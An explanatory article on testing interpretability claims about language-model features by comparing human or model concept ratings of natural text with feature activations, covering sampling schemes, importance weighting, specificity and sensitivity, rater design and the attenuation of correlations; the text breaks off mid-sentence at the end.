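# Comparing concept ratings of natural text with feature activations

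## What the method tests

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, and these lists make up the model's internal state. Nobody can tell what information about the text these numbers represent just by looking at them. Interpretability researchers therefore try to break the internal state into parts that people can understand, and they often claim that a part stands for a particular concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or fear.

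Researchers can test such a claim on ordinary text by comparing concept ratings with activations. Human or machine raters score how strongly each of many passages expresses the concept. The researchers measure how strongly the part in question responds to the same passages, then check whether the two sets of numbers rise and fall together.

### Features, activations and descriptions

A *feature* is a direction or learned unit inside the model that yields one number for each token and that researchers propose as standing for a concept. The number is the feature's *activation*. (Many papers also use "activations" for the internal state as a whole, which takes some getting used to.)

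Many of the model's own neurons are poor candidates for units that each represent one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper suggests one possible cause, which is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. If so, the units to look for are these combinations.

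The usual tool for finding them is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite the internal state as a sum of a few active features from a large set. Training penalises errors in the rewriting and also penalises feature activity, so that most features sit at exactly zero on most tokens. For a single feature, the activation on a token whose internal state is $\mathbf{x}$ is

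$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \max(0,\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of $\mathbf{x}$, and $b$ is a learned offset. If the weighted sum plus the offset comes out negative, the activation is zero and the feature is silent.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 of these were active on a given token, and roughly 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. A feature's number has meaning only within its own SAE because, as *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) points out, each model and layer has a separate SAE.

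Features can also come from contrasting texts. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal state over the stories for that emotion, starting at the 50th token of each story, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result for "afraid" is a direction that captures what sets the stories about fear apart from the rest. They also removed the main ways in which the internal state varies on emotionally neutral transcripts. The feature's activation on a new token is the projection of the model's internal state at that token onto the direction. This activation can be negative and is almost never exactly zero, so researchers must choose the level above which the feature counts as active, whereas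 zero is the obvious cut-off for an SAE feature.

SAE features start without names because the training doesn't use concept labels. A contrast direction is named after the concept the researcher asked the stories to be about, but it may respond to something else. In both cases, the *concept description*, a short text describing what the feature should respond to, is a hypothesis. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys ways of producing these descriptions. Commonly, a language model is given the text fragments that activate the feature most and writes a phrase such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". The phrases vary with the prompt and the model that writes them, and they are often too broad.

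### The claim about activity and the claim about effects

The method tests whether the presence of the described concept in the model's input accounts for when the feature is active. It does not test whether the feature affects the model's output.

A feature that Templeton and colleagues found for errors in code illustrates the difference. It was active on a misspelt variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but inactive on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero. These results are evidence about when the feature is active, but the researchers say they do not establish a corresponding effect on the model's behaviour. To test for one, they used steering, which means setting a feature to a chosen value while the model runs. When they forced the feature to a high value on a prompt with correct code, the model wrote an error message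 that the code would not have produced.

In that case the description fitted both the activity and the effect, but it doesn't always. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a study of features for style and emotion, reports that steering with a feature a language model had rated 10 out of 10 for comedy pushed the output towards embarrassment. A feature rated 10 for beauty produced awe, and one rated only 7, for "atmospheric", produced awe in all three trials. Some mismatch is to be expected with SAEs because they are trained only on the internal state, not on what the rest of the model does with it, so a feature could in principle reflect a pattern in the text that the model never uses, as Bricken and colleagues note.

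### Four steps and two lists of numbers

A research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) applies the procedure to several features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them is described as "brain sciences", which covers discussions of neuroscience and related academic research on brains or minds.

1. Sample text. The researchers took 160,000 snippets, each 128 tokens long, from a broad text dataset.
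2. Rate it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received each snippet together with the concept, wrote out some reasoning about how often the snippet mentions the concept and how central the concept is to its meaning, and then gave a relevance score from 0 to 10.
3. Record activations. The researchers ran the model under study on each snippet, inside a longer context of 2,048 tokens, and noted where in the snippet the feature was active.
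4. Compare. They counted the feature as having detected the concept if it was active anywhere in the snippet, and worked out how often this happened among the snippets that contained the concept.

The rating prompt contains the snippet and the concept, but no information about the feature's activations. This matters because a rater who could see the activations might give ratings that match them.

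After the third step every sample has two numbers attached to it, and with $n$ samples this gives two lists:

$$\mathbf{a} = (a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n), \qquad \mathbf{c} = (c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n)$$

Here $a_i$ is the feature's activation on sample $i$, and $c_i$ is the same sample's rating for the concept. The researcher gets $a_i$ by combining the feature's activations on the sample's tokens into one value, such as their maximum or mean. Every later calculation starts from the lists of $a_i$ and $c_i$ values.

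Suppose five snippets come from a textbook chapter on the hippocampus, a blog post about consciousness, a memoir of a father's stroke, a cake recipe and a review of a "mind-blowing" film. The concept ratings might be $\mathbf{c} = (10, 6, 5, 0, 0)$ and the feature activations $\mathbf{a} = (6.1, 0, 2.4, 0, 0.8)$. The lists broadly agree, but the feature doesn't activate on the blog post, which has a concept rating of 6, and it activates at 0.8 on the film review, which doesn't express the concept.

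### Specificity and sensitivity

Each kind of mismatch has its own measure. *Specificity* is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. *Sensitivity* is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present. To compute them one has to turn both lists into yes-or-no answers, for instance by treating a rating of 5 or more as "present" and any activation above zero as "active". With 10,000 samples, the (again invented) counts might be:

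| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Feature silent | 80 | 9,770 | 9,850 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Interpretability researchers use specificity to mean the share of samples with an active feature that contain the concept, which is 120 of 150 in the top row, or 80%. Sensitivity is the share of samples containing the concept on which the feature is active, which is 120 of 200 in the left-hand column, or 60%. In machine learning, these measures are usually called precision and recall. Medical statisticians define specificity differently and would calculate it from the "absent" column as 9,770 of 9,800, or 99.7%.

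A feature can easily score well on either measure alone. A feature that is active on every token has perfect sensitivity for any concept, and a feature that is active only on one sentence about neurons has perfect specificity for "brain sciences". Both measures also depend on the threshold above which a feature counts as active. Raising the threshold can only lower the sensitivity or leave it unchanged, and it usually raises the specificity.

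This effect can be large in practice. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, a concept that needs no rater because a program can recognise the characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5. The feature's sensitivity was weaker. For example, it was inactive on the Arabic prefix "al-" in five places, and another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places.

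The same researchers tested a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits, and found a correlation of only 0.38 between its activation and their program's score. They attributed this mostly to the program, which also gave high scores to hexadecimal strings, a different format for which the SAE had a separate feature. The test evaluates a feature and a description together, so a low score can mean that the feature misses part of its concept or that the description (here, a program) identifies the wrong concept, and the score alone doesn't show which. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) raise the same problem with descriptions in words in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*.

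### Why the strongest examples are not enough

A much quicker check is to read the twenty or so passages on which a feature is most active and see whether they share a theme. Researchers still do this often, and it's fine for getting a first idea, but it has several faults as a test.

A feature's top examples show only the top of its activation range. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons seem to stand for one thing in their top examples but respond to several unrelated things at lower activations. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is a mild case. Templeton and colleagues found that its strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones were also on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. They were not too worried, reasoning that large activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. That seems reasonable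 for judging how much a feature matters, but it is less helpful to somebody who wants to use the feature as a detector and has to decide what a mid-range activation means.

Top examples also provide no information about sensitivity, because the feature was active on all of them. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature whose top passages are all harmful requests. These passages are equally compatible with a feature that is active on harmful requests in general and one that is active on only a narrow subset of them.

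Extreme examples can make a feature look worse than it is, as well as better. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, rebuilt the 171 emotion directions in Gemma 2 27B, an openly available model, and ran them over 47,274 natural documents. For 90 of the 171, the most strongly activating token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word such as "the". A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". Eight of the ten directions in the joy family had the same top token, a digit in a placeholder for a person's name. It would be a mistake to discard the directions because of these tokens, since every direction was clearly more active on its own stories than on ordinary text, and the top passages mostly did contain the right emotion somewhere near the peak.

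### Why natural text

Measuring sensitivity requires passages that contain the concept. The quickest way to get them is to have a language model write some, but those passages cover only the uses of the concept that the model happens to generate. Templeton and colleagues did not measure sensitivity at scale, partly because they saw no unbiased way of generating text about a concept. The note from Anthropic two months later avoids this problem by having a model filter an existing corpus instead. The model then only has to recognise the concept when it appears, whereas a model writing the test would have to produce all the ways the concept might come up, in the right proportions. The argument is good, but it assumes that the corpus is a fair sample of how people write about the concept.

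Sofroniew and colleagues found a case where results on invented text were misleading. They wanted a direction that would track a character's lasting emotional state, even when the character hides it or talks about something else, so they fitted one to dialogues that a model had written for the purpose. On held-out dialogues, it identified the correct emotion out of fifteen between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the scenario, compared with about 7% for guessing. On natural documents, the activations were very low overall, and the passages with the highest activations had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the direction probably reflected quirks of the invented dialogues, which a test on more dialogues of the same kind could not have revealed.

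Finding enough relevant natural text can be difficult, however, and it is hardest for rare concepts. The 160,000 snippets in the Anthropic study included enough about brain sciences, but too few about the Golden Gate Bridge to measure that feature's sensitivity. Tian and colleagues generated their test passages instead, because this is more efficient than filtering a dataset and easier to extend to thousands of features.

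## Choosing the text samples

Rating a million passages takes far more work than recording a feature's activations on them, because a person or a large model has to read each one. Researchers therefore usually have activations for much more text than they can rate, and they have to choose which passages to rate. The same feature and description can give a correlation between ratings and activations of 0.31 on one selection of passages and 0.98 on another.

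### Random samples and rare features

Specificity, sensitivity and the correlation between ratings and activations describe how a feature behaves over a whole corpus. In a uniform random sample, every passage has the same chance of selection, so the concept and strong, weak and zero activations all appear in roughly their true proportions. Bricken and colleagues call completely random text the most principled basis for scoring, although they did not rely on it alone.

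Most concepts are rare, so a random sample contains few positive cases. The *base rate* of a concept is the share of the corpus in which it is present, and the base rate of a feature is the share on which it is active. If a concept's base rate is 0.1%, 1,000 random passages contain about one positive case, and there is a 37% chance that they contain none. Collecting 100 positive cases takes about 100,000 ratings. SAE features can be even rarer. Those in Bricken and colleagues' small model were typically active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, though the rate per passage is higher because a passage has many tokens.

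In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, a study of neurons in image classifiers, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that paying three people to label every image in their test set would have cost about $600 for one neuron and one description. They also point out that raters' mistakes matter more when a concept is rare. If 0.1% of passages contain the concept, a rater who wrongly marks 1% of passages as positive produces ten false positives for every passage that contains it.

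Using models as raters makes large samples affordable, but even Anthropic's sample of 160,000 snippets contained too few mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Most studies rate far less text and select it using feature activations that have already been computed.

### Selecting passages by activation

Rating only the passages on which the feature is most active takes the least work. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this method measures only specificity at a high activation threshold, which they call recall because they treat the description as a prediction of the activations. For a unit that responds only to pets, the description "animal" would get the same perfect score as "pet".

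*Top-and-random sampling* adds random passages, often in equal number, so that the raters also see text on which the feature is inactive. This is an improvement because a description that fits everything now scores badly. Bricken and colleagues object that a rarely active feature is inactive on nearly all of the random passages. The test then mostly measures whether the description can distinguish the feature's strongest activations from zero, and it provides little information about the range between them.

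To cover the range of activations in their human study, they divided it into 11 evenly spaced intervals between zero and the feature's maximum and drew equally from each. An annotator who did not know whether each unit was a feature or a neuron scored 412 intervals across 162 units, judging each interval separately against a hypothesis about the whole unit. The median score was 12 out of 14 for the features' intervals and 0 for the neurons', and the features' higher intervals fitted the hypotheses better than their lower ones. This design is good at finding the activation level at which a description stops working.

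Researchers can divide a feature's activation range into evenly spaced intervals or quantile bins. Weak activations are usually much more common than strong ones, so a sample drawn equally from evenly spaced intervals contains a much larger share of strong activations than the corpus does. Quantile bins each hold the same number of active passages, so a sample drawn equally from them follows the feature's usual behaviour more closely. However, they can group its rare, very strong activations with moderate ones.

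With either way of dividing the range, active passages are still far more common in the sample than in the corpus.

### A description that is ten times too broad

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 passages, and a feature is active on only the 2,000 (0.2%) that discuss chess. A researcher describes the feature as "sports and games", which fits 20,000 passages (2%), including all 2,000 about chess.

If $A$ means that the feature is active and $C$ that the description fits, the correlation between the two yes-or-no variables is

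$$r = \frac{P(A \text{ and } C) - P(A)\,P(C)}{\sqrt{P(A)\,(1-P(A))\,P(C)\,(1-P(C))}}$$

On the whole corpus this gives

$$r = \frac{0.002 - 0.002 \times 0.02}{\sqrt{0.002 \times 0.998 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}} \approx 0.31$$

Now take 500 of the 2,000 passages in the top 0.2% of activations, which are all about chess, and another 500 at random from the whole corpus. On average the random half contains one more passage about chess, nine about other sports and games, and 490 about something else. The feature is then active on 50.1% of the sample and the description fits 51.0%, so

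$$r = \frac{0.501 - 0.501 \times 0.510}{\sqrt{0.501 \times 0.499 \times 0.510 \times 0.490}} \approx 0.98$$

| | Whole corpus | Half top, half random | The same sample, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active, description fits | 2,000 | 501 | 2 |
| Feature silent, description fits | 18,000 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature silent, description does not fit | 980,000 | 490 | 980 |
| Correlation | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.31 |

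The correct description, "chess", would score 1.00 on either set of passages. It beats "sports and games" by 0.69 on the corpus, but by only 0.02 on the mixed sample. Specificity for "sports and games" is 100% on both, but its apparent sensitivity rises from 10% on the corpus to 98% on the mixed sample, which includes almost none of the 18,000 passages about other sports and games.

Real tests can be much smaller. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tried the scheme with 25 passages from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, and found that correlation often failed to penalise over-broad descriptions, though it does so reliably on uniform samples. In the chess example, a sample of that size has about a 64% chance of containing no passage on another sport or game, in which case "sports and games" gets a perfect correlation.

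### Importance weighting

A researcher who knows how likely each passage was to enter the sample can correct for the selection. *Importance weighting* gives passage $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of drawing that passage uniformly from the corpus and $q_i$ is the probability of drawing it under the scheme the researcher used. Weighted averages then replace ordinary ones throughout the calculation. With $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ as the weighted means of the activations and ratings, the correlation becomes

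$$r_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,(a_i-\bar a)^2 \; \sum_i w_i\,(c_i-\bar c)^2}}$$

In the chess example, passages that activate the feature make up 0.2% of the corpus and 50.1% of the mixed sample, so each gets a weight of 0.002/0.501, or about 0.004. The other passages each get a weight of 0.998/0.499, or 2. Multiplying the counts by these weights gives the last column of the table, which has the same proportions as the corpus and the same correlation of 0.31.

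The price is a noisier estimate. Everything now depends on the nine passages about other sports and games, and another random draw could easily have contained six or twelve. Six would give a correlation of 0.38 and twelve would give 0.27. Meanwhile the 501 active passages, which used up half the rating budget, carry 0.2% of the total weight. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

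$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which comes to about 501 here, from 1,000 ratings. (The active passages aren't wasted, since they measure specificity very precisely.) Nor can weighting make up for passages that the sample lacks. If none of the 50 passages in a small sample is about another sport or game, the weighted correlation is still 1.00.

Bricken and colleagues met this problem when they automated their scoring. They had Claude predict activations from a feature's description on 60 examples of nine tokens each, of which thirty came from across the activation range, ten were completely random, and twenty showed the feature's top tokens in other contexts. In an appendix they weighted tokens from the random examples by 1, and tokens from each activation interval by the share of the corpus's tokens that fall in it. (This is the ratio above, except that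 it ignores how many examples came from each interval.)

Because the features were so rare, almost all of the weight went to the ten random examples, on which the features were hardly ever active. Many features' scores fell close to zero. The authors complain that a description can now score well by predicting that the feature is inactive almost everywhere, while even a low rate of false positives ruins its score.

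The second complaint seems to me to come more from the rarity of the features than from the weighting. A description that fits ten times as much text as it should is a poor guide to when the feature is active. The more serious problem is that ten short random examples are far too few to estimate a false-positive rate, and weighting makes the whole score depend on them.

A better choice of $q_i$ reduces the noise. The variance of an estimated average of some quantity $h$ is smallest when passages are sampled with probability proportional to $p_i\,|h_i|$. For a correlation, $h_i$ is the product of the activation and the rating, each standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ratings aren't known in advance, so Oikarinen and colleagues, in their crowd-sourcing study, used guesses from a model that matches images to text. They also added a small constant so that every image had some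 chance of selection. This took about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same error in the correlation. Sampling by the squared activation alone was less efficient but still much better than uniform sampling.

It's unclear how much of that saving would remain for over-broad descriptions of SAE features. The validation tests used image neurons and paired each one with the label that correlated best with it, so the descriptions were about as good as the available labels allowed. In the chess example, even with perfect guesses, about 96% of the recipe's draws would come from the 2,000 chess passages. The passages that reveal the mistake are those about other sports and games, and the recipe would find them about as often as uniform sampling does.

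### Restricted range and missed cases

A test that rates only text on which the feature is active leaves out every passage that contains the concept but does not activate the feature.

Selecting on activation also distorts the correlation among the passages that remain. If every passage has an activation between 8 and 9, there is hardly any variation for the ratings to follow, and accidents of wording or rating can swamp it. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. When the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation in the selected passages is

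$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation in the whole corpus and $u$ is the standard deviation of activations in the selection divided by that in the corpus. If $r$ is 0.8 and the selection has a quarter of the original spread, $r'$ is only 0.32. So a weak correlation among a feature's top passages is poor evidence against the feature. A selection with more spread than the corpus makes $u$ greater than 1 and inflates the correlation, and top-and-random sampling has that effect.

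Rating silent passages that resemble active ones can help find missed cases. In the 2023 study, the examples that showed top tokens in other contexts served this purpose. For a feature active on "the" in machine-learning text, they would contain "the" in other kinds of text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws up to 50 "harder negatives" per feature, which are passages where the feature is silent but another feature with a similar direction is active. For the chess feature, these might include passages about bridge that activate a card-game feature, which would quickly show that "sports and games" is too broad.

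These passages are deliberately untypical, so a researcher should report results on them separately or weight them before estimating anything about the corpus. The 2026 study reports its results on them separately from its results on random negatives.

### Text for describing and text for scoring

The rater should not be given the passages that were used to write the description. Suppose eight of the ten passages that most strongly activate a chess feature come from reports on one tournament in Reykjavik. A model that reads them may describe the feature as "chess tournaments in Iceland". This description would seem accurate if tested on the same ten passages, since it fits eight of them, but it would fit almost no new passages about chess. For this reason, Oikarinen and colleagues make separate data a general requirement in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

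The text used for descriptions and the text used for scoring should come from different documents. Two snippets from the same tournament report share a subject, a vocabulary and perhaps whole sentences, so putting one in each set means the sets are no longer independent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses separate articles for the two sets, with about 500,000 tokens in each. Web corpora need further care because the same boilerplate or news story can appear on many pages.

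Text can also stop being held out after the first test. If a researcher reads the scores, rewrites the description and scores it again on the same passages, the description has been fitted to those passages. When a direction is built from contrasting stories, those stories are not held out either. Testing on fresh passages from the same corpus shows only that the description holds for that corpus, and it may not hold for another.

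### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly sample text from across the feature's activation range and add passages that don't activate it. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the open-source research group EleutherAI gives the model that describes the feature examples from each tenth of its activation distribution, so that the description reflects weak activations as well as strong ones.

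*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) sorts documents into quantile bins by the feature's maximum activation in each, with an extra bin for documents where the feature does not activate. A model then uses the feature's description to guess which bin a document came from. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test, with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages for each description.

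| Study | Text for scoring one feature |
|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 60 examples: 30 from across the activation range, 10 random, 20 with top tokens in other contexts |
| Dugan and colleagues | 50 documents, from quantile bins and a silent bin |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 active and 4 silent passages of 128 tokens |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | up to 50 active passages from four quartiles, 50 random silent ones, up to 50 harder negatives |

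These designs are reasonable for comparing descriptions under identical conditions, but their scores do not estimate agreement over the corpus unless they are reweighted. With four active and four randomly chosen silent passages, "sports and games" would have about a 93% chance of a perfect score. Even with 50 of each, it would make only about one error on average. Of the options in the table, the harder negatives in the last row protect best against this.

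With small samples, scores can also depend heavily on which examples are drawn. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated several automated tests on two models while varying one choice at a time, including which activating examples they drew. For scores based on predicting activations in Pythia-160M, a small open model, the draw accounted for 59% of the total variance, and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

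They also measured how much of the variation between scores came from lasting differences between features. When they redrew the examples, this share was at most 0.35 across four scoring methods and both models. They count anything below 0.5 as poor. For three of the four methods, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance.

Average scores over many features were much steadier, so a small sample can still support a claim about a whole SAE, but it is weak support for a claim about one specific feature. Researchers making such a claim should score the feature on several independent draws. Van der Ben and colleagues ask that papers report the number of draws, the corpus, the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected those examples.

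Their checks also show that a sampling rule can determine which features get a score. They took 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each corpus. Requiring exactly ten activating examples per feature cut the number of usable features in Apertus-8B, the larger model, by 51%. Results from a test with such a rule apply only to features common enough to meet it.

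## Having people or models rate the text

After researchers choose the passages, a person or language model scores each one using a *rubric*, a written scale that explains what each score means. Both kinds of rater make mistakes, and even a small error rate can have a large effect on the correlation between ratings and activations.

### What the rater sees

At a minimum, the rater needs the concept description and the passage. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a model only one text and a list of feature descriptions, without activations. The model returns a 1 for each feature present in the text and a 0 for each absent feature. Even with this simple prompt, rating was expensive enough that the researchers rated only 1,000 of their 5,000 texts.

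The exact wording matters a lot. That prompt tells the rater to count a feature as present if the text has the property or "is related to the feature's concept". Under this rule, a passage about a draughts club might count as being about chess. A looser rule can raise a feature's specificity but not lower it, because more of the text that activates the feature now counts as expressing the concept. It usually lowers the sensitivity, because the feature doesn't activate on many of the newly included passages. Scores from studies with different rules are therefore hard to compare.

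Matching rules can also be loose when a model judges descriptions directly. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a judge model compares two descriptions of the same feature and counts them as a match if one covers a subset of what the other covers, so "chess" would match "sports and games".

The rater should not see the activation, but many prompts reveal part of it by highlighting the tokens on which the feature is active. The highlights help because a passage can mention several things, and the rater otherwise can't tell which of them the feature responded to. But if only the active passages have highlights, a rater could distinguish them from the inactive ones without reading the text.

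*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) highlights random tokens in the passages that don't activate the feature, about as many as are highlighted in the passages that do, so that raters can't tell the two apart just by the presence of highlighting. But highlighting can still make a word look important, and a rater who expects a feature for fear may read some fear into a highlighted "dark".

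The choice between plain and highlighted text changes the scores. EleutherAI has two tests in which a model sees a feature's description and some passages. In the one called detection, the passages are plain and the model picks out those that activate the feature. In the one called fuzzing, the passages have highlights and the model picks out those with the correct tokens highlighted. Paulo and Belrose computed both scores for 105 features and found a correlation of only 0.64 between them. The fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.77 with how well people did on a related task, against 0.48 for detection. (The people also saw highlights, which may explain some of the difference.)

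A description can also bias raters. In the design that Oikarinen and colleagues call perhaps the most common, raters see only inputs that strongly activate a unit and say whether the description fits them. These raters can soon guess that the expected answer is yes. Mixing in passages for which the researcher already knows the answer helps.

Tian and colleagues had annotators check whether their generated texts expressed the features' concepts. The annotators saw several texts that activated a feature, but no description of the feature, and judged how closely a new text resembled them. Of the 102 new texts, about 20% activated the feature, 20% came from a different feature, and the rest were generated texts that had failed to activate it. The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, nearly as high as the 83% for the texts that did activate the feature.

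Researchers who compare several methods need to hide more information from the rater. Wang and colleagues withhold the names of the SAEs so the judge can't favour one of them, and they finalise each description before the judge sees the passages used for scoring.

### The 2023 human study

Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they trusted no metric more than human judgement. In their human study, one annotator, Adam Jermyn, scored all 412 activation intervals without knowing which units were features. He was a co-author of the paper and had helped write the rubric.

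He did see the activations, and he had no ready-made description to test. For each unit, he looked at the text that activated it and the tokens it made more likely in the model's output. He then formed his own interpretation and scored it as follows.

| What the annotator judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Whether the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
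| Whether the unit's effects on the output fit it | 0–3 |
| Whether any output effects that did not fit differed clearly in size from those that did | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14 because a unit with full marks for its output effects has no ill-fitting effects to separate. "Specific" in the last row describes the interpretation, so "DNA sequences" would presumably score higher than "technical text". This differs from specificity in the sense of the share of activating text that contains the concept.

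The neurons' median score of 0 meant that the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis. The researchers considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, including the features' median of 12, though they called this judgment very subjective.

Up to three of the 14 points come from effects on the model's output, so the total is not purely a rating of text. Because the other items add up to at most 11, an interval with a score of 12 has at least one point for output effects.

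The gap between 12 and 0 is too large for the annotator's generosity to explain, unless he was generous only to features. That is possible in principle, because the blinding may have been imperfect. Somebody who had worked on both features and neurons could probably tell that a unit responding to citations, dialogue and Korean text was a neuron. Nobody else scored the same intervals, so we don't know how closely another annotator would have agreed with him.

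### The 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet

Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues had a model do the rating. They had already settled on a description for each feature, and Claude 3 Opus judged how well it matched passages in which the activating text was highlighted. The rubric ran from 0 to 3:

- 0: the concept has nothing to do with any part of the passage, compared with ordinary text from the internet.
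- 1: the concept is only vaguely related to the passage, or it is related to a part that is not near the highlighted text.
- 2: the concept is loosely related to the highlighted text, or it is related to the text around it.
- 3: the description cleanly fits the highlighted text.

The middle scores cover both text related in meaning to the concept and text that is merely near a mention of it. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a highlighted mention of a different bridge might get a 2, and so might a highlighted "the" a few words away from the right bridge. The scale also doesn't measure how strongly a passage expresses the concept, since a passing mention of the bridge and a whole essay about it can both get a 3. It is therefore reasonable for measuring specificity but poor for testing whether stronger expression goes with stronger activation. The 0-to-10 scale that Anthropic used in its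 research note two months later suits that test better because it accounts for how central the concept is to the snippet.

Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, which represented the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The researchers picked these features because they are straightforward to interpret, and they say the four are not representative. They also checked some of the ratings by hand.

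They plotted how often each rating occurred at each activation level. The passages with strong activations all matched the feature's description closely, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened. Every rated passage activated the feature, so the plot shows only specificity.

The researchers then applied the same rubric to randomly chosen features and to neurons in the previous layer, and found the features significantly more specific. This comparison is more useful for learning about SAE features in general than the four hand-picked examples.

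The researchers offer several explanations for the lower ratings at weak activations. The strength of the activation might represent the model's confidence that the concept is present. The feature might respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas, just as the Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The SAE might have failed to separate two features cleanly, or other features with overlapping directions might interfere. The description might also be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low activations. Even so, they often found some link to the concept at low activations. For instance, the transit feature was weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts.

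The ratings look the same whichever of these explanations is right, but the difference matters for judging the feature. If weak activations represent low confidence or related ideas, we would expect a good feature to have lower ratings at low activations, and this would even raise the correlation. If weak activations come from interference or a poorly trained SAE, they are errors.

### Most activations are weak

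*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post about the study, objects that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is usually active on text that has little to do with the bridge. The post estimates that at least 90% of the feature's activations, and perhaps 99%, are in the weak group. Under the study's own rubric, the bridge would therefore be rated irrelevant to the median passage that activates the feature. The post compares naming the feature after its strongest examples to calling water "the drowning liquid".

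Templeton and colleagues largely anticipated this objection. They say the largest activations influence the model most, and they expect very weak ones not to mean much. They add that setting activations below some threshold to zero can improve specificity without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse.

Both sides can be right because they average over different things. Suppose a feature has 900 weak activations with an average strength of 1 and 100 strong activations with an average strength of 10, and its description fits 20% of the weak ones and all of the strong ones.

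- Counting every activation equally, the description fits 280 of 1,000, or 28%.
- Weighting each activation by its strength, it fits $(180 \times 1 + 100 \times 10)/(900 \times 1 + 100 \times 10)$, or 62%.
- Counting only the strong activations, it fits 100%.

The 28% is the relevant figure for flagging text whenever the feature is active, since 72% of the flags would be false. The 62% is more useful for judging what the feature contributes to the model's computation, if activation strength is a fair guide to influence. The 100% is a fair summary only if the researcher also states the threshold and accepts that counting only activations above it will miss more of the text that contains the concept.

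### How rating errors lower the correlation

Suppose that each rating is the sum of the score the passage deserves and a random error,

$$c_i = t_i + e_i$$

where the errors are unrelated both to the deserved scores and to the activations. The *reliability* of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from the deserved scores:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_c^2}$$

Random errors add to the spread of the ratings without adding to their covariance with the activations. The observed correlation is therefore

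$$r_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,t)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,t)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_t}\cdot\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_c} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho}$$

This is the *attenuation formula*, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliability of the ratings is 0.6, the observed correlation is $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.62. Even a perfect feature could not have a correlation with these ratings higher than $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.77.

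To estimate the reliability, researchers can have two people rate the same passages independently and correlate their ratings. Averaging over more raters helps, since $k$ raters with independent errors have a combined reliability of

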